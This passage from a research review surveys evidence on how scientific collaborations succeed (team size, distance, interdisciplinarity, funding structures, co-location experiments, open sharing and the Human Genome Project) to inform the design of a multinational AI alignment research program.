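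Xu and colleagues checked whether inventive people simply prefer flat teams by comparing the same person across teams, adjusting for team size, grants and career age, and the association held. They still describe the causes as unclear. The type of project could explain the association, since a scientist may well give juniors more say on a speculative project than on a routine one. The data are also imperfect, because contribution statements record who got credit for an idea, not necessarily who had it. The dispute over reference lists affects the finding on developing work, but not the one on unusual combinations, which Xu and colleagues calculated from the papers' topics. If the association is causal, a consortium could gain some of the benefit without changing its size by letting junior members help design the research they carry out.

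### Working at a distance

A multinational effort will have members in different cities unless it moves them all to one. Lin, Frey and Wu compared on-site and remote teams in 20 million papers published from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They counted a team as on-site if all its members worked in the same city, so a collaboration between two universities in Pittsburgh qualified.

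The chance that a paper was disruptive was 28 percent for on-site teams and 22 percent for teams more than 600 kilometers apart. Most of that gap disappeared when Lin, Frey and Wu adjusted for field, period, team size, career age, mix of disciplines, closeness of ties and the individual authors, leaving 20.4 percent for on-site teams and 19.5 percent for remote ones. The adjusted figures for patents were 58.2 and 56.5 percent. These differences are small, and the adjustments did not include reference length. On-site papers were also more likely to introduce a new scientific concept (0.40 percent, compared with 0.32 percent of remote papers), and this measure does not depend on citations.

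On-site and remote teams differed more in what people did. Lin, Frey and Wu used the same contribution statements as the study of flat teams and followed 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63 percent of their on-site papers and 51 percent of their remote ones. They performed experiments about equally often in both, at 42 and 43 percent.

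Distance also seemed to discourage juniors and seniors from developing ideas together. In on-site teams, two authors were about equally likely to develop an idea together whether or not their citation records were similar. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33 percent for authors with equal records to 23 percent for those whose records differed most. An alignment program that relies on a few well-known researchers to train newcomers would have reason to bring both groups together in person, at least while they are choosing problems.

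The comparison cannot show that distance caused the change in roles. A scientist might work out an idea at home and then contact a laboratory abroad that has the right instrument. The foreign partners would join late and perform experiments, as in the data, but they would not have helped develop the idea even if everyone had worked in one city. Surveys of funded projects and forced moves of laboratories provide separate evidence on distance.

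### Combining disciplines

Alignment research draws on fields that seldom work together, and Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, estimated what such combinations cost. They studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centers with ties to industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. The journal version appeared in 2017. They scored each article by the fields in its reference list, giving a higher score when the fields were many, evenly represented and unlike one another. The formula is

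1 − Σ s p₁ p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of references in two fields, s is how similar the fields are, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over every pairing, including each field with itself. An article with half its references in each of two fields scores 0.4 if their similarity is 0.2, and only 0.1 if it is 0.8.

A scientist at the 80th percentile of this score had published 24 articles and received 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. Individual scientists also published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary. Citations to interdisciplinary papers varied more, with more hits and more flops. The citation benefit is less certain than these totals suggest, because the net effect was slightly negative when the model also included the citations lost by publishing fewer papers.

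The delay seems to arise during the research itself. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, reports that interdisciplinary papers spent no longer under review. In a survey matched to 68 papers, interdisciplinary teams reported that communication was harder and less clear, though the differences were only marginally significant with so few responses. Spanning many fields did not reduce output as long as the fields were similar. Scientists who published in several disciplines, but kept each paper within one, were more productive than others.

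The penalty was smaller for people who had worked together before, so a program that reshuffles its teams every year would keep incurring the larger one. Leahey and colleagues also found almost no penalty in fields where mixing disciplines is normal, such as the life sciences. Alignment research may come to resemble those fields, but a new team of machine learning researchers and cognitive scientists should expect a slow start. A funder could avoid the delay by letting each discipline write its own papers, but then nobody would be paid to combine their work.

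### From papers to programs

All these studies analyze individual papers, while founders have to design a whole program. A consortium of 300 people who write in groups of four would appear as 75 small teams in the databases, which would not show the shared computers, standards and meetings that connect them. A program might also need both small and large teams, since Wu and colleagues found that successful small-team research often became the basis for later work by large teams.

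The teams are also much smaller than the proposed efforts. Huang and Xie put every paper with ten or more authors into one group, and the adjusted figures on distance cover teams of two to ten. Growing from three authors to nine may pose quite different problems from growing from 90 to 900, when an organization needs managers, formal rules and a budget office. These records don't show whether the trends continue that far.

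The disruption studies also leave out failures, because they exclude papers that were never cited. Among the papers Huang and Xie could have used, 39 percent of those by single authors had never been cited, compared with 14.5 percent of those by ten or more authors. The remaining solo papers are therefore more strongly selected for success than those by large teams, which would bias the comparison in favor of small teams.

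The main weakness of this evidence is that people choose their teams. Following the same scientist from one team to another controls for differences in talent, but not for differences between projects. Researchers tend to work with one or two partners until they know what needs doing, and then recruit many. Large teams would therefore produce work that develops existing ideas even if size had no effect on anyone's originality. The studies are also not independent of one another, because Lingfei Wu co-wrote the papers on team size, hierarchy and distance, and the hierarchy and distance papers use the same contribution statements.

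## Surveys and comparisons of publicly funded projects

Publication records don't show how a team divided its work, and they omit teams that never published. Researchers can partly avoid both problems by starting from a funder's list of grants, which includes projects that produced nothing, and asking participants how they worked together. Most of this evidence comes from two US agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

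### Universities, disciplines and coordination

In *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 62 collaborations funded by NSF. Participants reported that projects spanning many disciplines did as well as the others. Projects spanning many universities were less well coordinated and had fewer good results.

Working across universities can be harder than working across disciplines. A psychologist and a computer scientist may not agree on what counts as evidence, but if they work on the same campus, they can meet over lunch. Two computer scientists at different universities have to arrange visits, deal with two administrations and fit their work around two teaching calendars.

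*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined which kinds of coordination were associated with better outcomes in 491 NSF projects. Projects produced more new knowledge and tools, and trained more students, when the investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge with one another. Projects with more universities coordinated less and achieved less.

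Cummings and Kiesler then used mediation analysis to test whether the lack of coordination explained the weaker results. They measured how much outcomes fell as the number of universities rose, then repeated the measurement while holding the amount of coordination constant. Most of the fall disappeared, so coordination accounted for most of it. This suggests that a project with many universities can avoid much of the penalty if it coordinates enough. However, these projects coordinated the least, perhaps because each meeting and handover takes them more effort.

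The analysis cannot show whether coordination led to success or the other way round, since members of a project that is going well have more results to share and more reason to meet. Self-reports could also create a link between the two where none existed, because an investigator who is proud of a project may remember both its meetings and its results as better than they were. Participants cannot know how the same project would have gone with fewer universities. Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, a review of research on the size of science teams, classed both studies as weak evidence about causes.

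*Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013) measured output by publications and citations instead. It compared the output of 549 research groups before their projects started and five to nine years later, which helps separate the effect of the group from the talent its members already had. Larger groups were more productive, but each additional member added less when the group included more disciplines or institutions.

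To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each extra member of a one-discipline group adds 0.4 papers a year, and that each further discipline lowers this gain by 0.1. An extra member would then add 0.3 papers a year in a group with two disciplines and 0.1 in a group with four. With four disciplines, a large group would still publish slightly more than a small one.

The 2013 study measured how a mix of disciplines changes the value of adding people, so its results need not contradict the 2005 study, in which having many disciplines did no harm. For example, a psychologist, an economist and a computer scientist may work well together, while a group of 20 from the same three fields may split into three camps.

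Although larger groups publish more, several small teams may publish more in total for the same money. Cummings compares one team of 15 people funded at $1.5 million with three teams of five funded at $500,000 each. If a team of 15 writes 20 papers and each team of five writes 10, the three small teams together write 30. Cummings expects one large team to publish more when its members can work fairly independently, and three small teams to publish more when the work must combine several disciplines, institutions or interdependent tasks. This is an informed guess, because none of the research he reviewed varied team size at random. He also left out groups of more than 15 people. Still, a project that needs machine learning researchers and cognitive scientists to solve a problem together is closer to the case in which he favors small teams.

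Cummings notes that some teams do their research together after winning a grant, while others split the money and work separately. Working separately can be worthwhile, and it avoids much of the coordination. A funder who wants integrated work has to ask for it specifically and check that it happens.

Funders also influence the results by deciding which groups exist. Cummings reports that among proposals that reviewers rated equally good, NSF panels tended to fund those with more people and universities. The panels may have treated size as a sign of quality. Journal editors and readers might do the same, in which case part of a large team's advantage in publications and citations would come from how others perceive its size.

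Counting authors can also give the wrong team size. Cummings imagines a team of five that loses two members before applying for a grant, adds two as a condition of funding, loses two during the research and adds two to help write the paper. The paper has five authors, but nine people took part. Success may also attract new members and so make a team larger.

### Research centers and separate grants

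An NIH program allows a closer comparison of two ways to fund the same field. In 1999 NIH's National Cancer Institute began funding Transdisciplinary Tobacco Use Research Centers because it thought tobacco research had split into isolated specialties. Each center had to run at least three subprojects, each about the size of an ordinary NIH research grant. The centers also had to provide shared administrative and technical support, fund pilot studies, develop researchers' careers and collaborate with each other.

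*Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) compared six of these centers with tobacco research funded through R01 grants, the standard NIH grants for projects that investigators propose themselves. The centers ran 39 subprojects between 1999 and 2009, 33 lasting five years and six lasting ten. Tobacco scientists helped select R01 grants that were similar in topic, scope, timing and duration. One comparison group contained 39 grants with the same durations as the subprojects, and the other contained 21 grants that had run for ten years, as the centers had.

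| | Six centers (39 subprojects) | 21 ten-year grants | 39 duration-matched grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in year 2 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Papers in year 3 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Papers over ten years | 579 | 359 | 251 |
| Average co-authors per paper | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Average journal impact factor | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Papers a year per subproject or grant | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| Subprojects or grants with no papers | 1 | 0 | 10 |

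The centers published fewer papers than the ten-year grants at first. If NIH had judged them on their second year, it would have seen six papers against 28. By the fifth year the centers had overtaken those grants in total papers, with 161 against 128. After ten years they were 61 percent ahead, although Hall and colleagues describe the lead as about 40 percent. Papers from both appeared in journals with similar impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited.

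Hall and colleagues attribute the delay to the work of setting up the centers. Staff had to build shared facilities, and researchers from different fields had to agree on goals and vocabulary. Earlier research had found conflicts, staff turnover and problems with meetings in the centers' first three years. More of the investigators were also early in their careers.

Founders may be able to do some of this work before the main grant. *Integrated clinical research ensembles*, a study of medical research teams, reports that members' publication rates rose almost as soon as the teams formed. These teams had already prepared a joint proposal to compete for internal funding, which may have got them through the awkward early period. They also included people who already published a great deal, so a new group of strangers should not expect the same result. A small planning grant would still be a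 cheap way to find out whether prospective partners can agree on a problem.

The ten-year lead is harder to interpret than the delay. The 39 subprojects totaled 225 project-years and, at 1.66 papers a year, produced roughly 370 papers. The 21 ten-year grants totaled 210 project-years and produced 359. Research inside a center was therefore about as productive per project-year as research under a long separate grant. The other 200 or so center papers came from the shared facilities, the pilot studies and joint work between centers, which Hall and colleagues excluded from the subproject figures.

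Those 200 papers may be a benefit of collaboration, since separate grants would have produced no joint papers between centers. They may also be the result of NIH spending more money. Hall and colleagues did not compare cost per paper, so their study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Selection affects both sides of the comparison. R01 grants that last ten years have usually survived a renewal, and reviewers tend to renew projects that have published. Two very productive grants held by the same investigator raised that group's average from 1.09 to 1.70 papers a year. The study also selected centers for survival, because it covered only the six with continuous funding out of the eight that the program eventually supported. Hall and several co-authors worked for the National Cancer Institute, which had created the program.

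The centers' clearest advantage was consistency. Only one of their 39 subprojects published nothing, compared with 10 of the 39 duration-matched grants. Hall and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain this, since the centers' researchers presented their progress twice a year, went through a formal midcourse review and received visits from NIH staff. A funder could require the same of separate grants. But in exploratory research, a group that must show progress every six months may avoid questions that take three years to answer.

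Other NIH institutes have tried to measure whether linked projects achieve more than separate ones. NIH's P01 grants support several related projects under one award, and NIGMS, the institute for general medical sciences, requires that doing the projects together offer an advantage over doing them separately. *Comparative Study of P01 and R01 Grant Mechanisms*, from NIAID, the institute for allergy and infectious diseases, compared 80 P01 grants with 273 R01 grants. About 30 percent of the P01 grants and 75 percent of the R01 grants had fewer than 1,000 citations, but a grant that pays for several projects should collect more citations than a grant that pays for one. The main reason for having P01 grants is "research synergy", and the evaluators could not develop a systematic measure of it.

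### Rules in physics collaborations

The NSF and NIH studies cover groups with a single grant or center, while a multinational effort would join many institutions. The 53 physics collaborations that Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum compared are closer to that scale. Their four types differ in who leads and how much is written down:

- Bureaucratic collaborations had a clear hierarchy, written rules and specialized roles.
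- Leaderless collaborations also had formal rules and administrators, but no single scientist in charge of the research.
- Non-specialized collaborations had a scientific leader but fewer rules and a looser division of labor.
- Participatory collaborations, the usual form in particle physics, made most decisions by consensus and relied little on formal authority.

Particle physicists could work by consensus partly because they needed the same accelerators and so had little choice about working together. An alignment group that dislikes a decision can usually leave and continue on its own computers, so a consortium's director could not count on the same willingness to compromise.

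A collaboration's type does not seem to determine whether it succeeds. According to the National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), the three researchers found in a later book that some formal organization and management helped all four types, including participatory collaborations. Collaborations that used new technology or faced difficult logistics benefited from professional project managers who handled budgets and schedules.

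Although scientists value their independence, the participants liked bureaucratic rules that protected their right to collect and use data and stopped any one institution from imposing its interests on the rest. Administrators also bought the instruments, which left scientists more time for research. A small university in an alignment consortium might want similar protection, such as a written guarantee of access to a company's models, because otherwise it would depend on the company's goodwill.

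The physics evidence compares only collaborations that got started, so it cannot show how many proposed ones collapsed during negotiations. Collaborations may also adopt formal rules partly in response to trouble. Genuth, Chompalov and Shrum (2000), in *How experiments begin*, found that collaborations that had more difficulty forming became more formal. If those collaborations were also harder to run, comparing them with less formal ones would understate how useful rules are.

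Partnerships between universities and companies bear more directly on alignment, since companies own the most capable AI models. The National Research Council cites a review by Barry Bozeman and Craig Boardman, who found that such partnerships failed most often when formal or informal management was weak or missing. Earlier acquaintance and trust were important for success, and formal structures helped manage conflict where trust was absent. Formal rules also have to be enforced. In a study of Australian research centers run jointly by universities and industry, partners rarely enforced their contracts and relied on trust instead. When researchers thought that others had broken that trust, they lost enthusiasm, and some withdrew. Bozeman and Boardman also noted that few studies examine failed partnerships, so the evidence for this advice is limited.

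### Promotion rules

Researchers also consider their careers when deciding whether to join a collaboration. In 2015 the National Research Council concluded that universities typically lacked clear criteria for judging a promotion candidate's contributions to a team. It had no systematic data on how often candidates lost tenure for this reason. Its best figures came from a survey of 60 institutions with NIH awards for translational research, which aims to turn laboratory findings into treatments. Of the 42 that replied, 32 mentioned collaborative or interdisciplinary work in their promotion guidelines. Most had made only small changes, such as suggesting that candidates explain their role in papers on which they were neither first nor last author. Few offered other criteria, and those were vague. Institutions without such awards probably do even less, since the awards exist to support team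 research.

Vague criteria hurt junior researchers most. The sociologist Robert Merton observed that readers give most of the credit for a paper to its more eminent co-author, a pattern he called the Matthew effect. But when a paper is retracted for misconduct, citations to the earlier work of less eminent co-authors fall substantially, while eminent co-authors lose few. A newcomer who writes with a famous alignment researcher therefore takes more risk than the famous co-author and gets less credit.

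The National Research Council recommended that universities and disciplinary associations write principles and specific criteria for dividing credit. It praised the University of Southern California, where faculty had developed authorship rules through a series of workshops. It also pointed to the contribution statements that some journals require, and to a proposed standard list of 14 roles for them, from conceiving a study to providing resources. Such statements would help with consortium authorship, which physicists at CERN handle through their own rules. But the statements only help if promotion committees read them, and committee members may be short of time and rely on journal names instead.

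A decade later, the National Academies' 2025 report still found that promotion policies appeared to discourage collaboration. An alignment effort could not change the rules of hundreds of universities, but it could employ people directly or write detailed letters about what each person did. The letters would be cheaper and would let people return to ordinary academic jobs.

### Leadership and training

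Both National Academies reports favor training for research leaders and teams. Scientists usually become center directors because of their research, which does little to prepare them to settle a dispute between two departments or manage a late budget. The 2015 report recommends formal leadership training and describes an NSF program that places a social scientist in each center to observe how it works and tell the director about emerging problems.

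The evidence for training comes mostly from teams in other kinds of work. Studies of science teams are scarce, according to the 2025 report, so its advice relies heavily on this other research. Some lessons probably carry over, such as how to run a meeting or give criticism, but others may not, because a surgical team knows its goal and soon learns whether it succeeded, while an alignment team may disagree for years about what its goal is and whether it has been met.

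Leaders of whole programs must also decide how much to direct the centers they fund. In 2006 NIH began a network of centers for translational research, each with a budget of $4 million to $23 million a year. When the Institute of Medicine reviewed the network in 2013, it saw progress in training and community engagement but criticized the management. NIH had let the centers mostly direct themselves and had steered them mainly through funding announcements, whose priorities changed from one round to the next. The Institute of Medicine recommended stronger central leadership and a strategic plan.

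Closer supervision can also cause problems. NSF's Science and Technology Centers received $1.5 million to $4 million a year for up to ten years. An outside review in 2009 credited them with encouraging established researchers to take more risks, but warned that the annual review teams gave changing and inconsistent advice. In a federated structure, leaders could reduce both problems by keeping the same reviewers for several years and publishing priorities that last as long as the grants. These program evaluations relied on publication counts, participant surveys and expert judgment, and did not compare the programs with similar ones under different management, so they provide better evidence of what people complained about than of which remedies would work.

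### Collaboration plans

Writing a collaboration plan is the recommendation that follows most directly from the Cummings and Kiesler studies. The National Research Council advised leaders of new research centers to put expectations in writing, including how partners will do the work, communicate, manage money, share data and assign credit for papers and patents. It also advised funders to require such plans in proposals for team research. A plan covers both activities that predicted good results in the 491 NSF projects, because partners have to decide who is responsible for each task and how knowledge will pass between them.

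A useful plan for an alignment project would address the disputes likely to arise. Suppose a company promises two universities access to an AI model, and the universities promise to test whether it deceives its users. The plan could state which version of the model the universities will receive and for how long, whether the company may delay publication of a damaging result, who owns the tests afterward, and what happens if the company withdraws. These questions will be much easier to settle before anyone knows the result.

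A plan also helps a funder see whether the partners have thought about working together. Cummings recommends asking applicants to justify the size of their team and, if the project involves many disciplines, institutions or interdependent tasks, to explain how they will combine their results. Reviewers would judge both answers. This might counteract the panels' apparent preference for large groups, and would discourage applicants from adding a partner only to make a proposal look broader.

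The evidence for plans is indirect. In the NSF data, projects did better when people coordinated more, but people who write a good plan might have coordinated anyway. Applicants can also copy a plan from an earlier proposal and ignore it once they are funded. Partners in exploratory work would need to be able to revise their plan as results come in.

Cummings suggests a way to test whether reviewing such plans helps. A funder that already uses several panels could assign proposals to them at random. Some panels would judge team size and plans for combining the work, the others would use the ordinary criteria, and the funder would compare how the chosen teams performed. Random assignment would make the two sets of proposals similar, so a later difference in performance would probably come from the review. The trial would not separate the effect of writing a good plan from the effect of choosing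 teams that can write one, but a funder that only wants better projects may not need to know which effect was responsible.

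## Experiments and natural experiments on collaboration

Good researchers choose good collaborators, so comparing people who collaborate with people who don't mixes the effect of collaboration with the effect of talent. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers write four papers a year and the other 50 write two, regardless of who they work with. If 40 of the stronger researchers and 10 of the weaker ones join a consortium, its members will average 3.6 papers and everyone else 2.4. Members will look 50 percent more productive than nonmembers, although joining didn't change anyone's output. If a funder chose the 50 members at random, both groups would average about three papers.

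Funders rarely select scientists at random, so researchers who study collaboration also look for natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a building closure or a war, changes who can work with whom. These are nearly as good as random selection if the event did not favor people who would have done well anyway.

### Meeting

In 2012 Harvard Medical School offered $50,000 grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three identical evening events, and about 400 people did. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly divided each evening's guests among four rooms, where they spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas to one another beside posters. Afterward everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so sharing a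 room mainly added the chance to talk.

Of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room, 19 applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who had attended the same evening in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application by 75 percent. Because joint applications were rare, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 112 percent. If the rooms had made no difference, about 11 same-room pairs would have applied together, so sharing a room led to roughly eight additional partnerships. Reviewers did not score the same-room pairs' applications higher than others.

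The gain came from people who already worked on related problems. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs shared a clinical area, such as neurology, compared with nine of the 33 other pairs. Sharing a room made no measurable difference for people in different clinical areas.

Six years later, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, checked whether the meetings had led to published work among 306 of the participants, whose electronic badges had recorded who talked to whom. On average, pairs who had shared a room wrote no more papers together than other pairs, but the results differed by field. Among people whose clinical areas partly overlapped, talking led to an estimated 1.2 extra joint papers per pair, though the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6. Among people in the same area, it led to about one paper fewer, perhaps because they turned to other partners or saw each other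 as rivals.

These estimates are fragile. Only 1.9 percent of the pairs had partly overlapping areas, and the same method implies that same-area pairs who talked later cited each other −2.2 times, which is impossible. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size, but even the direction is uncertain for the partly overlapping pairs.

An evening event is cheap, so a few new partnerships may justify it even if most never lead to a paper. The founders of an alignment effort might do better to fill each room with people interested in the same problem, such as detecting deception in AI models, than to mix disciplines.

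### Working in the same building

Publication records and surveys both show weaker collaboration at greater distances. On the Jussieu science campus in Paris, for example, two laboratories in the same building were once 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as two in different buildings. But this evidence cannot rule out that people and laboratories move close to those they already want to work with.

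After France banned asbestos from public buildings, an outside agency cleared a French campus in five waves over 17 years. It often moved laboratories at short notice and gave them little say in where they went, so friendships between researchers had little influence on which laboratories ended up together. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used the moves to follow 383 pairs of laboratories that came to share a building and 248 pairs that stopped sharing one. It compared each pair's record before and after its move, and subtracted the change over the same years among other pairs.

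Becoming neighbors raised two laboratories' chance of publishing together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 times the average rate of 0.4 percent for all pairs. The rise began two years or more after the move. It probably would have begun before the move if laboratories had lobbied for space beside partners they had already found. The effect came mostly from pairs that had previously used different keywords and cited different work, and so had presumably known little about each other.

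Catalini found no clear fall in collaboration after neighboring laboratories moved apart, although the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate one. His explanation is that proximity mainly helps people find partners, who can then keep working together from a distance. But separated laboratories gradually stopped citing the same literature, and their joint papers were less likely to be among the most cited quarter. New neighbors' joint papers were 1.36 times as likely to be in that quarter.

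Laboratories also seem to have worked with their neighbors in place of other partners. During the moves, they did less of their work with other laboratories on campus and more of it alone, perhaps because the agency had put them beside people they would not have chosen. A founder who moves everyone to one site may change who works with whom without increasing the total amount of collaboration.

Pairs were also only 170 meters apart on average and never more than about 450 meters, so former neighbors could still meet for lunch. The study therefore gives only weak support for bringing researchers together for two or three years and then letting them go home to different countries. It does suggest that a visit of a few weeks is too short, since the Paris neighbors took years to produce joint work.

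### Longer and more forgiving funding

A program must also decide how long to fund people and what to do when they fail. The economist Gustavo Manso has argued that people explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Someone whose pay depends on this year's results will repeat what worked last year. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this idea in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing two ways of funding American biologists.

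The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organization, typically appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds people instead of projects, so scientists can drop an idea that isn't working. The first review is lenient and ended 15.5 percent of appointments, while the second ended 28 percent of those that remained. Recent achievements predicted who stayed only at the second review. Scientists who lost their appointments received funding for two more years while they looked for other support. An NIH R01 grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project with defined results, and reviewers often want preliminary evidence that the project will work.

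The institute chose its scientists for their promise, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a fair comparison group. They took 73 scientists appointed from 1993 to 1995 and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended on outside grants, especially from NIH. From characteristics such as gender, earlier NIH funding and number of highly cited papers, they estimated each person's probability of appointment, p, and weighted each prize winner by p/(1 − p). A prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10 percent chance gets 1/9. After weighting, the prize winners resemble the appointed scientists on those characteristics, and they could then compare how much each group's output changed.

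By this comparison, appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and of papers in the most cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The appointed scientists also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the least cited paper they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, since simply picking future stars would not be expected to lead to more flops. The appointed scientists also changed topics more and used newer keywords.

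The two groups' output was nearly the same for about three years and diverged only after four or five. A funder that reviewed both groups after three years would have seen no benefit. In alignment research, where results are harder to judge, an early review would be even less informative.

The comparison has two main weaknesses. The institute's committee may have noticed ambition that does not show in a publication record, and weighting cannot correct for that. The appointment also came with more money, prestige and expert feedback. Azoulay and colleagues note that the institute's scientists published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH money. So the study is evidence for the whole package, given to a small number of outstanding people, and cannot show whether longer grants alone would have the same effect. These scientists also each ran their own laboratory, so the study bears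 more on a federated structure than on a central laboratory.

### Sharing unfinished work

Members of a consortium can share results as they get them or wait until the work is finished. The public Human Genome Project released its DNA sequences within 24 hours, while its commercial rival, Celera, relied on patents and contracts. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) compared sharing results during the work with sharing them at the end, using a two-week programming contest.

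They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs such contests, to write a program that would identify the gene segments making up 100,000 genetic sequences. The website scored every submission automatically for speed and accuracy. Boudreau and Lakhani divided the programmers into three groups of equal skill:

- In the open group, everyone could read and reuse each submission as soon as its author entered it.
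- In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end, though everyone could see the scores.
- In the mixed group, submissions were secret in the first week and open in the second.

Each group competed for $2,000. In the open group, half the money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

Fewer people in the open group submitted anything, and they put in less effort, but the group produced better programs at lower cost. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, the open group's scores rose steadily and ended up clustered near the best result. The closed group tried more approaches but spent much of its effort on weaker ones. Sharing helped people improve what already worked, but it also led them to explore fewer alternatives.

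Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the open group's better programs are not a general finding, but say the trade-off should carry over to other settings. They needed large groups to see how a whole community behaves, so they had only one group per rule. Despite the 733 participants, the main comparison is between two groups, and one unusually good or persuasive programmer could have changed the direction of a group's work. The mixed group's results agreed with the main comparison, which slightly strengthens it. The prize rules also differed between the groups, so the differences in results may not be due to sharing alone.

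The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that early sharing probably suits problems that have a workable solution, and that waiting may suit those that don't. Shared tools and test suites in an alignment program resemble the first kind, and the search for a new way to verify a model's goals resembles the second. But the contest's scoring was reliable, so a method that spread through the open group was better. If alignment groups copied the method that did best on a flawed test, early sharing would spread the flaw too. That is a reason to have some groups work independently for a time before they compare results.

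### Broken international ties

Governments sometimes end collaborations that scientists want to keep. During the First World War scientists on opposing sides lost contact, and afterward the victors shut German and other Central Power scientists out of international conferences and associations. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less Nobel-nominated work, and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

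The comparison accounts for some of the war's other effects, such as lost funding, because these also hurt scientists who had relied on research from their own country. It works less well if other effects fell harder on the fields that depended on foreign work, for example if the war drew more of their members into military research.

A more recent case is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department program begun in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, which made collaboration with Chinese researchers riskier and harder to fund. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) found that the average quality of publications fell for Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans, and that these researchers turned to other partners. The decline was larger among the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. The pandemic began little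 more than a year after the program did, leaving a short period in which to observe the program's effect alone, and citations are only an early measure of quality for papers this recent.

Both studies suggest that scientists lose when governments cut them off from the leading work in their field. They are weaker evidence that a government can create an equal gain by founding a joint project, because the scientists had formed the broken ties voluntarily and had reason to value them. The studies do support a modest provision in a multinational agreement guaranteeing that researchers keep access to one another's publications and meetings if their governments fall out.

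### Choices with causal evidence

Randomized experiments provide evidence on arranging first meetings between researchers and, from a single contest, on when to share unfinished work. Natural experiments provide evidence on where to put people and whether to protect international ties, and a careful matched comparison supports giving exceptional scientists long-term funding that tolerates failure. None of these studies compared ways of governing a project with hundreds of members, such as whether a director or a council chooses the research, or whether one organization employs everyone. To test that, a funder would need to randomly assign governance rules to dozens of comparable projects. A large program could more easily run experiments internally, by randomly choosing which groups receive five-year grants or share their drafts early.

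## Case history: the Human Genome Project

Evidence on how to govern a research project with hundreds of members comes mainly from the histories of real ones. The Human Genome Project, the model behind recurring calls for a genome project for AI, ran from 1990 to 2003. Twenty centers in six countries worked out the order of most of the 3 billion bases in human DNA. Partway through, its managers replaced a loose network with a small group of large centers, which allows a comparison of the two arrangements within one project. But the project is a famous success, and much of its history comes from the people who ran it.

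### Three main funders and many centers

The US Department of Energy, which ran the country's nuclear laboratories, acted first, shifting $5.3 million of its budget into genome research in 1986 as an extension of its studies of radiation and health. Academic biologists were suspicious, and one called the plan "a scheme for unemployed bomb makers" (Lambright 2002, *Managing "Big Science"*). In 1988 NIH agreed to collaborate with the department and hired James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, to lead its part. In Britain the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, opened a large sequencing laboratory, the Sanger Centre, in 1993. Other governments paid for their own laboratories.

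From 1988 to 2002, NIH provided about $2.4 billion and the Department of Energy about $950 million. The Wellcome Trust had added $306 million by 2000. Only a small part of this money went to sequencing human DNA. The rest paid for things such as maps, new technology and the genomes of simpler organisms. NIH led because it had the most money, but it could not give orders to the other two funders, and nobody controlled the whole budget.

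In 1988 a National Research Council panel advised mapping the genome, which means finding landmarks along the DNA, before sequencing it. The panel also opposed giving the work to one or a few large centers. Watson began with six university centers and built up to perhaps a dozen, each with its own procedures and quality controls. Having several centers let researchers try different methods while nobody knew how to sequence on such a scale. It also gave many members of Congress a local reason to support the project while Congress was cutting other big science.

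The public project's drawback was its slow progress. By May 1998 it had spent about $1 billion and sequenced 4 percent of the human genome, largely because so little of the money had gone to human sequencing.

### From many centers to five

Francis Collins, the geneticist who succeeded Watson in 1993, worried that the project would miss its 2005 deadline. In 1996 NIH gave several centers pilot grants to test faster ways of sequencing human DNA. The grants ran for two years, with a third year only for centers that performed well. By the end of 1997 Collins had seen enough of the centers' output to have a good idea of which were best.

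In May 1998 the project gained a competitor when Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for $300 million. He planned to skip the mapping, break the DNA into random fragments, sequence them all and have a computer fit them together. NIH had rejected his 1994 proposal to use this "shotgun" method on a bacterium, saying it would not work, but by 1995 he had done it. Celera intended to sell access to its data, and the public project's leaders feared that Congress would see no reason to keep funding their work.

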